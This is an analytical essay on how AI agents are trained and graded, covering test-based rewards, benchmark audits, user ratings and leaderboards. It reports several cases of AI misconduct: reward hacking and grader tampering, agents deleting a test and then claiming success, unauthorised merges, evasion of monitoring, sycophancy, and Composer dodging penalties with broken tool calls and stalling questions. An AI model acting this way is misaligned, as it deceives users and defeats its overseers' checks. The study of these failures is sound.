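The remedies apply less directly to agents, because these experiments trained models to answer questions and an agent can also investigate. Suppose a check reliably shows whether the work is right but reduces the reward by $k$. An agent that checks its work and delivers it only if it is correct has an expected reward of $q-k$. With $L=4$, $q=0.6$ and $k=0.1$, the expected reward is −1 for delivering unchecked work, 0 for abstaining and 0.5 for checking. A reward that covers only answers and abstentions would teach the agent to abstain even when it could have checked its work with one test run.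 The same applies to asking the user a question, if the benefit of the answer is likely to outweigh the interruption.

Stopping midway isn't free either. An agent that has cancelled a customer's old flight but not booked the new one leaves the customer worse off than if it had never begun. If stopping at that point costs $s$, continuing pays when

$$q>\frac{L-s}{1+L}.$$

With $L=4$ and $s=2$, the threshold falls from 80% to 40%. An agent should therefore be most cautious just before its first irreversible step, so a single threshold for the whole task is not enough.

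Collapse may be a greater danger for agents than for models that answer trivia questions. Developers select training tasks that the model sometimes fails, and a model that passes 4 of 16 attempts at a typical task would lose points on average by trying, even with $L=1$. That satisfies the first condition for collapse, and the model would easily learn to give up on the first step. Requiring it to attempt every task and report its confidence avoids this in training. In use, though, the owner can discard a finished software patch that has a low confidence score, but a low score on a refund arrives after the money has been sent. For actions like refunds, the agent has to report its confidence beforehand, and that estimate has to be accurate. If the underconfident agents on CORE-Bench had handed back every task where their confidence was below 50%, they could have given up much of the work they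 were about to complete correctly.

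## Passing the tests and doing the work the user asked for

Training for honest confidence requires a way to judge which answers are correct. An answer key usually does this for factual questions. Developers rely on tests to judge changes to a program, but an agent can pass the tests without doing what the user wanted.

### What the tests check

SWE-bench grades bug fixes with the same two kinds of test that MiniMax uses in training. Fail-to-pass tests check that the bug is gone, and pass-to-pass (regression) tests check that the rest of the code still works. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the agent gets the bug report and the old code but never sees the tests. MiniMax's *M2.1* (2026) describes test results as a valuable training reward because they avoid the noise of human labels.

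Suppose an online shop's checkout crashes when the basket is empty, and the owner asks an agent to make it show a total of zero. The fail-to-pass test adds up an empty basket and expects 0. The pass-to-pass tests add up a few ordinary baskets. Four different patches could pass all of them:

- The first handles the empty basket and changes nothing else.
- The second returns 0 whenever anything goes wrong, so a basket with a corrupted price is now free.
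- The third fixes the bug with forty tangled lines where three would do.
- The fourth fixes the bug and also replaces the shop's payment library.

Each patch earns a reward of 1, but the owner would be happy only with the first. The tests also would not show whether the agent obeyed an instruction the owner added halfway through, such as to leave the database alone, because a programmer wrote the tests before the conversation.

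*The MiniMax-M2 Series* explains that the fail-to-pass method may not suit new features, because their tests often call code that doesn't exist until the feature is written. For these features, MiniMax extracts the newly added tests and checks that the original programmer's solution passes them. For performance work, it looks for tests that show a stable and significant difference in speed. These methods let developers grade more kinds of tasks, but still only by how the program behaves under the chosen tests.

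### How many passing patches maintainers would merge

In March, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four active maintainers of open-source projects judged patches written by agents. Two maintainers were from scikit-learn, one was from Sphinx and one was from pytest. All three projects supply tasks for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected from SWE-bench in 2024. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, covering 95 of the tasks. Nobody told them whether a person or a model had written a patch. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

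To find out how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches they would merge on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%.

On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, and the unadjusted rate was 35 points below. These gaps imply that agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would have merged their patches on about 23%. Maintainers would therefore have accepted roughly two in five of the agent patches that passed, compared with two in three of the human patches. The 68% baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's intervals leave out. Even with a baseline of 55%,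 the adjusted gap would be about 16 points.

Maintainers rejected some patches that passed the tests for failing to fix the bug properly, and others for breaking code elsewhere in the project. They also rejected patches for poor quality, such as verbose code or disregard for the project's conventions. Someone who needs a script for one afternoon may not mind untidy code, but they would still want the bug fixed.

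A benchmark score can rise without much benefit to maintainers. Between two successive Claude models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the number of passing patches in the review rose from 51 to 60, but the share that maintainers would merge hardly changed. Many tasks had moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. That may be progress, since untidy code is easier to repair than wrong code, but maintainers still have to repair it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models.

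METR does not conclude that agents are incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR expects better prompting to solve many of the problems. However, METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. Weak evidence suggests that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrinks and is no longer significant when the comparison is limited to models that led the field at release. None of the models is newer than Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the gap today could be smaller or larger.

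METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it was about 50 minutes based on test results and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. The individual estimates are rough because few SWE-bench tasks take a person very long.

### Tests that reject correct work

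The maintainer study assumed that any patch that failed the tests was unacceptable. METR checked this on 31 failing patches covering 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected valid work. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, published in February 2026, found far more problems. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description for 59.4% of those tasks.

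That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, even if the 362 tasks outside the audit have no faults. The research organisation Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed. METR's check is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit, but the two measured different things, and a patch that fails an unfair test can still be bad. METR's 31 patches were also not a random sample, and a result of one task in 27 is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

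OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro, the harder benchmark it had recommended as a replacement, and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks. Five software engineers also reviewed every flagged task and judged 249 to be broken.

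The two audits found four main kinds of flaw, and each would teach a model something different if developers used the test as a reward:

| Flaw | Illustration | Behaviour that the reward would reinforce |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict test | The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that the bug report never mentions | Guessing or remembering the original programmer's choices |
| Requirement missing from the description | The tests cover three bugs, but the description mentions one | Changing more than the user asked for |
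| Low-coverage test | An incomplete fix passes | Stopping early |
| Misleading description | The description contradicts what the tests require | Disregarding the user's instructions |

Programmers can easily create strict tests by accident, because they write tests to check one particular solution. When OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, it gave the example of a test that required the exact wording of a warning. The programmers had agreed on that wording in a discussion the agent could not read.

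The usual filter for training tasks may not remove such flaws. Suppose all 16 attempts at an easy task fix the bug, but only 4 happen to use the function name that the test requires. Training then reinforces those 4 and discourages the other 12, which are just as correct. A training system can't distinguish this task from a moderately hard one that the model solves a quarter of the time, which is the kind developers like to keep. A task whose test no attempt can pass does less harm, because the system drops it.

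Models can also pass an unfair test from memory, which doesn't help them with a company's private code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter missing from the task description, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI found signs that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview had all seen some of the benchmark's problems or solutions in training.

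The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The agent-assisted review found that 27.4% of the tasks are broken. If so, a model that passed every sound task and no others would score 72.6%, so at least 7.7 points of the top score come from broken tasks. By the engineers' count, at least 14 points do. Low-coverage tests probably explain some of these passes, since they let incomplete fixes through. For the rest, the models must have guessed or remembered what the tests required, unless the flaws were mild enough for some correct solutions to pass.

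### When agents go after the grader

In the cases so far, the agent tried to fix the program and the grader misjudged the result. An agent can also engage in reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for instance by finding the expected answer or tampering with the tests.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and obtained three very different results, depending on how it scored cheating. METR defines cheating as any attempt to score higher by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold.

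| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts avoids assuming that the model would have failed, but leaves no data on several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it thinks the model's abilities in software and research are not far beyond those of its rivals.

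The first treatment best reflects what matters to someone who asked for a working program, because an answer obtained by cheating does not show that the agent can do the next job. A training system that fails to detect cheating applies the third treatment, since it gives every successful cheat the full reward. The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours therefore gives a rough idea of how much cheating can inflate a score on these tasks, but it doesn't measure how often models cheat in ordinary use. METR notes that prompts and task wording also affect how often a model cheats.

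OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, but METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions. In its system card for GPT-5.6, quoted by the trade publication R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledges cases in which the model cheated or fabricated research results.

Models seem to reward hack more on hard tasks. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave nine coding models 20 difficult tasks from the Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM projects, with three attempts at each. Gui had blocked the network and removed the later versions of the code, so the models could not find the answers. Nearly every model searched for them anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. They rarely did so on easy problems.

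Gui argues that models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked the answers. That is plausible, because searching for answers would have earned rewards whenever it succeeded, but the experiment did not vary the training. Persistence learned from other difficult work could have a similar effect. Incomplete task descriptions may also contribute. Some of the 20 tasks look trivial, such as correcting an email address in a copyright notice, so they may be difficult partly because the agent was not told some details.

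*EvilGenie* (2025) offers some evidence that unclear tasks contribute to reward hacking. It found reward hacking in all three commercial coding agents it examined, and far more on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, but the comparison included only 9 ambiguous problems and 145 clear ones. If the pattern is real, using a strict test for a vague task penalizes honest solutions and also makes reward hacking more likely.

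No single figure describes how often agents cheat, because measured rates vary widely between tests. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks, so a high score on this benchmark did not require cheating.

The security company Gray Swan found a wider range in December 2026. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the company's results for 25 test scenarios: 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The scenarios were designed to reveal reward hacking, so the rates compare models in situations that encourage it. Even so, the differences are large enough to suggest that developers' choices matter a great deal.

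IT之家's *AI 作弊率测试出炉*, a Chinese report on the same tracker, calls the July 2026 Hugging Face incident a well-known case of reward hacking. In that incident, OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled cybersecurity test and attacked the AI platform. The report also mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. A faulty reward may therefore affect a model's behaviour beyond the tasks it grades.

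### Misreported success and unrequested actions

Related behaviour also occurs in everyday work, where there is often no benchmark score to gain. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. About 2% contained a severe case of overstated success, and about 2% contained a severe attempt to evade monitoring. One agent converting a set of tests deleted a test it could not convert, then announced that the conversion was complete. Others merged code into a project's main version without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

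If 2% of sessions include a severe case of overstated success and sessions are independent, someone who runs 50 of them has a 64% chance of encountering at least one such case. The user may not notice, because users often rely on the agent's report to decide whether to check its work.

Developers have observed similar behaviour before release. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists sweeping changes to make a local fix, deleted tests, and placeholder data in what appeared to be live systems. Monitoring also flagged about 0.2% of training episodes for behaviour involving information the task deliberately hid, and instructions to avoid this behaviour did not always prevent it.

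An agent that makes sweeping changes may be trying to help, while one that conceals deleting a test is misleading its user. A pass/fail reward encourages both behaviors if the tests pass, because it doesn't penalize extra changes or false reports. Developers could improve the tests, the task descriptions or the grader, but each approach has drawbacks.

### Better tests and clearer tasks

More thorough tests are the most direct fix for patches that don't work. *SpecBench* (2026) shows how much ordinary tests can miss. It gives the agent a specification and visible tests that check each feature separately, then runs hidden tests that use several features together, as a real user would. Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size.

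This gap is too broad a measure of reward hacking, though *SpecBench* treats it as one. An agent that honestly overlooks how two features interact produces the same gap as one that writes code only for the visible tests. The program fails for the user in either case, and adding combined tests to the reward would penalise both. The agent would then be trained on those tests, so the developer would need another hidden set to find out whether the improvement was real.

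*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses this division in its experiment. It trains four small models on 1,461 programming-contest problems with a deliberately leaky evaluator, and uses a stricter evaluator only to audit the results. A solution that passes the leaky evaluator but fails the strict one exposes a weakness in the reward. The strict evaluator could no longer be an independent check if it were also used to compute the reward.

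Models can write tests much more cheaply than people can, but training them to write good ones also requires a good reward. MiniMax's earlier M1 model wrote tests to choose between its own candidate fixes. Its reward was poorly designed, so it kept writing tests that were too simple, and many wrong fixes passed. For the M2 series, MiniMax turned bug fixes into exercises in which the agent must write a test that fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code. Such a test is guaranteed to detect the original bug, but it might still accept a bad fix, such as the shop patch that returned zero for every error.

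Developers can also check whether the task description and the tests agree. MiniMax has a model compare the two and add missing information to the description. This should remove many of the flaws that OpenAI found, and it costs little compared with human review. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts examine each of 1,699 candidate problems, about 5,100 reviews in total, and serious flaws still remained. MiniMax reports that its M2.1 training data contain more than 140,000 software tasks, so having five reviewers check each one would take 700,000 reviews.

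Automated review has its own errors. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI's engineers most often chose low-coverage tests as the fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agent-assisted review did so for only 4.1%. That difference matters for training. A test that lets bad work through is harder to notice than one that nobody can pass, because the reward rises and nothing appears to be wrong.

Complete descriptions also make training less like ordinary use. A bug report that names every function and edge case is fair to the agent, but few users write one. A model trained only on such reports gets little practice in working out what a vague request means or asking when it can't tell. In its terminal tasks, MiniMax partly counters this by removing hints from the descriptions and grading all versions of a task with the same tests. But if a developer removes a detail that the tests still require, the original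 flaw returns.

### An agent that uses the finished application

When an agent builds an application from scratch, no tests exist for it yet, so MiniMax has a second agent start the application and try it out. MiniMax calls this method Agent-as-a-Verifier. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes three layers of checks.

The first layer checks whether the application installs, builds and opens without errors. If it doesn't, the system rejects the attempt immediately. In the second layer, the verifier clicks buttons, fills in forms and tries to complete the main tasks the application is meant to support. The third layer judges the application's appearance, including layout and colours. The verifier passes or fails each criterion and must supply evidence for its verdict. MiniMax then uses the overall pass rate to decide which attempts to keep as training examples.

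Having an agent use the application comes closer to the user's experience than testing isolated functions or having a model judge a screenshot. A button that looks right but does nothing would fail. But this method takes more computing than a test suite, because each verdict requires running the application and having the agent work through many steps.

A verifier that checks criteria written by experts narrows the gap between grader and user, but it misses anything the experts left out, and an overall pass rate can hide an essential failure. An online shop that meets 19 of 20 criteria scores 95%, even if customers can't pay. A developer could reject any attempt where payment fails, as MiniMax does with applications that don't start, but someone has to decide which requirements are essential for each application.

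The verifier also checks the running program, not its code, so it would miss many of the faults that led maintainers to reject patches. For appearance, MiniMax focuses on standards that different judges tend to agree on. This makes the reward more consistent, but a user may care about a quality on which judges disagree.

### Rubrics for readability and instructions

A rubric, or written list of criteria, can cover qualities that no program can test directly. MiniMax's rubric for office work covers critical errors, unwanted behaviour and depth of reasoning. A separate check removes work with invented data or references. For code, the company plans to reward readability, modularity, complete comments and good descriptions of changes. It is considering grading these qualities with a mixture of code-analysis tools, verifier agents and human preferences.

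Such a rubric would address some of the maintainers' complaints, but its criteria are also proxies. A reward for complete comments could lead an agent to comment on every line, even when the code is already clear. Rubrics are more useful when they test a specific requirement, such as an instruction to keep an old interface working, because reviewers can usually agree on whether the agent met it.

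MiniMax's OctoCodingBench uses checklists in this way to measure how well coding agents follow instructions. The instructions come from the user and from places that an agent can easily forget during a long task, such as project files, tool descriptions and reminders from the scaffold. MiniMax published these scores alongside results on SWE-bench Verified, all obtained in the Claude Code scaffold:

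| Model | SWE-bench Verified | OctoCodingBench |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | 69.2 | 13.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 74.0 | 26.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2 | 22.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73.1 | 26.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on the tests but came third on following instructions. Between M2 and M2.1, the instruction score nearly doubled while the test score rose by 4.8 points. These results suggest that developers can improve both scores together, and that the test score is a poor guide to the instruction score. But MiniMax designed the checklist and credits M2.1's gain to targeted optimisation, so users may have seen a smaller improvement.

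A fixed checklist also works poorly when instructions change midway. If the user asks for a new page and then decides to change the old one instead, an agent that follows the original list does the wrong work. The grader has to track which instructions still apply at each point. MiniMax plans to train with simulated users who change their requirements.

### Penalties for cheating and for doing too much

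A penalty for cheating has to outweigh the reward that a successful trick would earn. Suppose an honest attempt passes with probability $p$, and a trick passes with probability $h$ if nobody notices. A detector catches the trick with probability $d$, in which case the agent loses $F$ points. The trick has the higher expected reward when

$$(1-d)h-dF>p.$$

Let $h=0.9$, and suppose a caught trick brings no reward and no penalty ($F=0$). For honest work to earn more reward on average than cheating, a detector must catch 11% of tricks on an easy task with $p=0.8$ and 94% on a hard task with $p=0.05$. The higher threshold on hard tasks fits Gui's observation that models go looking for answers mainly on hard problems. With a penalty of 1 point ($F=1$), the detector must catch only 45% of tricks on the hard task.

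Training can undo that advantage by making the detectable tricks rarer. Those that remain are harder to catch, so $d$ falls. If $d$ drops below 45%, cheating again becomes the better strategy on the hard task. METR warns that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to evade detection. METR also welcomes OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since such training could teach the model to hide its intentions.

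False alarms are also a problem because they can penalize agents for useful research. Programmers routinely read a project's history to understand a bug, and Gui counts this as honest work even when it happens to reveal a later fix, but a cruder detector would flag it.

Penalties for unrequested changes raise a similar problem, because some extra changes are necessary. Fixing a function may require updating every file that calls it. A penalty based on the number of changed lines is easy to compute, but the patch that made corrupted baskets free might be the shortest of the four and so receive the smallest penalty. A model could judge whether each change was necessary, but its mistakes would make the reward less accurate.

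Developers don't have to rely on a reward to stop an agent from taking actions that require permission. Many scaffolds can require the user's approval before an agent runs an unfamiliar command or works outside its assigned folder. A block on merging code into the main version would have prevented the unauthorised merges that Zhang found, whatever the agent had learned in training. However, approval requests interrupt the user, who may start to approve them without reading if there are too many.

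## User ratings, product data and simulated users as training signals

Tests, rubrics and penalties all require the developer to decide in advance what counts as good work. Developers can instead learn from the people who use the agent, by collecting their ratings, watching what they do with the agent's work, or giving different versions to different groups. They can also have a second model simulate the user.

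| Signal | What the developer records | How it shapes the model | What biases it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit ratings | Thumbs up or down, or a vote between two answers | Training rewards answers that users would probably rate highly | Only some users rate, and they judge before they know how the advice or work turns out |
| Implicit signals | Accepted edits, retries, complaints, abandoned sessions | Software converts each event into a reward | The same event can have several causes |
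| A/B tests | Average behaviour of two randomly chosen groups, each with a different version | The developer keeps or drops the new version | Tests are short, users have habits, and averages hide rare harm |
| Simulated users | A conversation between the agent and a model playing the user | A grader scores the conversation or the finished work | The simulator may not behave like a person |

Signals from real users have a clear advantage over benchmarks because they come from users' own tasks, wording and software. But they don't directly show whether the agent's work was correct, since a user who closes a session may have finished the job or given up.

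### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes this behaviour, called sycophancy, as tailoring responses to evaluators' quirks so that the responses look preferable without being better.

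OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company scores answers during reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users haven't rated the new answers that a model writes during training, so developers who use such data typically train a second model on past ratings to predict how users would rate them.

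The update also included changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A hypothetical example shows how harmless changes can add up. A user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. An honest answer scores 0.9 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight $w$ and the main reward has weight $1-w$, flattery earns more when

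$$0.6+0.3w>0.9-0.4w,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad w>0.43.$$

Suppose two changes each shift a quarter of the weight to approval. Together they would make flattery the better answer, though neither would alone.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good before the release. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no release test for it. It launched the update because of the positive user signals, a decision it later called wrong.

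The A/B test was not much of an independent check. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so the release decision relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new reward had encouraged. A model trained to earn more thumbs up will probably do well on such a test even if its advice has not improved.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

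OpenAI's explanation changed slightly over the following days. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. In a longer account on 2 May, it attributed the problem to several changes in combination. Under new release rules, problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality would become reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing.

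Long-term satisfaction is a better target than an immediate thumbs up because it can reflect advice that users later regret, but it still misses errors they never discover. Giving expert testers more influence would probably have helped in this case, but one case doesn't show how often their misgivings are justified. If testers feel that most updates are slightly off, blocking them all would also stop many good ones.

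OpenAI published no measurement of how far reliability fell, and the model's answers to factual questions may have changed little. The clearest loss was that its approval became weaker evidence that a user's plan was sound. Suppose half of users' plans are sound, and an honest model approves 90% of the sound plans and 20% of the unsound ones. A plan it approves then has an 82% chance of being sound. If a sycophantic model approves 99% of the sound plans and 90% of the unsound ones, its approval raises the chance only from 50% to 52%. Users hear more praise from the sycophantic model and may rate it higher. Rewarding high ratings could also encourage an agent to report favorably on unfinished work.

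### When votes become the benchmark

Human preference can also become a public benchmark, with the same pressure to raise the score. On Chatbot Arena, anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena, the organisation that runs it, converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. If two models have ratings $s_A$ and $s_B$, the estimated probability that A beats B is

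$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(s_B-s_A)/400}}.$$

A model rated 100 points above another is expected to win about 64% of the decided votes between them. Because the ratings account for the strength of opponents, some pairs of models can be compared more often than others.

In April 2025, Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick caused a dispute over which model an Arena rating describes. The version on the Arena was an experimental variant, and LMArena then added the version Meta had released for download. In a statement reproduced by the blogger Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the variant was customised for human preference. LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results and changed its policies.

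Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported a broader problem, based on data covering 2 million Arena contests and 243 models. Some companies had privately tested many variants before choosing which to release, including Meta, which tested 27 in a single month before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they say their experience of submitting its models prompted the study.

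Choosing the highest-scoring variant can raise a rating in two ways, and the dispute largely concerned the less important one, luck. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to win 51.6% of votes against an otherwise equal opponent, and says that new votes after release soon remove this advantage. LMArena also objects that a plot showing gains of over 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen amount of noise.

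Luck can matter more when a variant has fewer votes. In an experiment by the Cohere team, two copies of the same checkpoint scored 1069 and 1054, with margins of error of roughly 18 to 27 points. If those are 95% margins, the best of 27 identical variants would on average score 18 to 28 points too high. LMArena's correction should also work here. If a developer tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena plans to mark the model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes.

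The other advantage comes from choosing a variant whose style voters actually prefer, and new votes can't correct it. If one variant wins because it is warmer and more confident, it will keep winning after release. A model can become more popular with Arena voters without becoming more reliable, so LMArena's argument that any substantial rise in a rating must come from a better model holds only if "better" means more popular with those voters.

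Willison criticised LMArena's first replies for ignoring the incentive to submit dozens of variants and publish only the best score. LMArena publishes scores only for publicly released models, which stops a company from advertising a model that nobody can use, provided the released version matches the tested one. Companies still have an incentive to develop models to win votes. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every variant's score permanently and limiting each company to perhaps three private variants at a time.

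Companies can also train on prompts and votes from the Arena. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Training on a leaderboard's data can therefore greatly improve performance on a test resembling that leaderboard. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a model as the judge, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would gain as much with human voters. It also doesn't show whether users elsewhere benefit.

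Another disagreement, over how much data open models receive, is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues estimate that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data and models with downloadable weights another 29.7%. The total, 38.6%, is close to LMArena's figure of 40.9% for all open models. But these shares are split among many developers, while Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data. If training on Arena data helps, a few companies are much better placed to benefit.

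### Learning from accepted and rejected code

Implicit signals avoid asking users for a verdict. The code editor Cursor uses them to train Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. Pressing the Tab key accepts it. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

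$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25.$$

If the penalty for a rejected suggestion is a third of the reward for an accepted one, the model should make no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. Developers use the same kind of threshold to train models to abstain. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for edits elsewhere in the code.

To improve the model, Cursor adjusts its weights $\theta$ in the direction of

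$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,R(s,a)\big],$$

where $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ the suggestion and $R$ the reward. The formula makes rewarded suggestions more likely, but it only works as written if the suggestions came from the current version of the model. Cursor therefore has to release each new checkpoint to collect data for the next step. With over 400 million requests a day, it could complete a cycle in 1.5 to 2 hours.

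The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher than before. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the improvement came from withholding suggestions that programmers would have rejected. This helps programmers, especially when they are trying to concentrate, but acceptance doesn't prove that the code is correct.

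Training an agent this way is harder because the user's response may concern many steps of work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor applies the method to its coding agent, Composer. Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates the model, and then runs benchmarks, including its own CursorBench, to look for serious regressions before release. A complete cycle takes about five hours.

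In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the updates had these effects:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit remains in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the right direction. However, Cursor doesn't report the original rates or the margins of error, and the faster responses may account for some of the drop in dissatisfaction. An edit can also remain because nobody has looked at it.

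Composer also found two ways to exploit the reward. One was to deliberately issue a broken tool call on tasks where it was likely to fail. It learned to do this because Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, while failed attempts with valid calls earned a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. The case suggests that the common practice of excluding faulty attempts from training is risky when the agent can cause the fault, because the agent can then avoid the penalty for failure.

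In the other, subtler exploit, Composer began asking clarifying questions to postpone risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the incentive to ask never went away, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Jackson and colleagues noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward. Similarly, models can learn to refuse every question when training penalises errors but not abstentions.

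Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with live users but also harder to hide, because people trying to get work done will object. They say that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That condition is hard to meet. The GPT-4o update did well with the users who tried it, and Cursor credits monitoring, not complaints, with catching Composer's unnecessary questions. Live use probably exposes visible annoyances quickly but is much less likely to expose errors that users like or don't notice.

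Composer currently gets most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a fault that appears a month later is unlikely to affect the reward. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer jobs, because users will judge a finished piece of work. That should help with obvious failures, but it will make it harder to work out which of several hundred steps caused the user's reaction.

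### What an A/B test can miss

An A/B test affects training by determining which version developers keep, much as a benchmark does when they use it to choose a checkpoint. It doesn't usually supply a reward for individual answers. Its main strength is random assignment. If users of the new version keep more of the agent's edits, the developer can be fairly sure that the new version caused the difference, rather than that it attracted better programmers.

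Random assignment doesn't make the chosen measure meaningful, and it gives little protection against rare harm. If an update doubled the rate of seriously damaging sessions from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, a developer would need about 23,500 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. Somebody would also have to recognise the damaging sessions, and a user whose rash decision was encouraged by a sycophantic answer may be recorded as satisfied.

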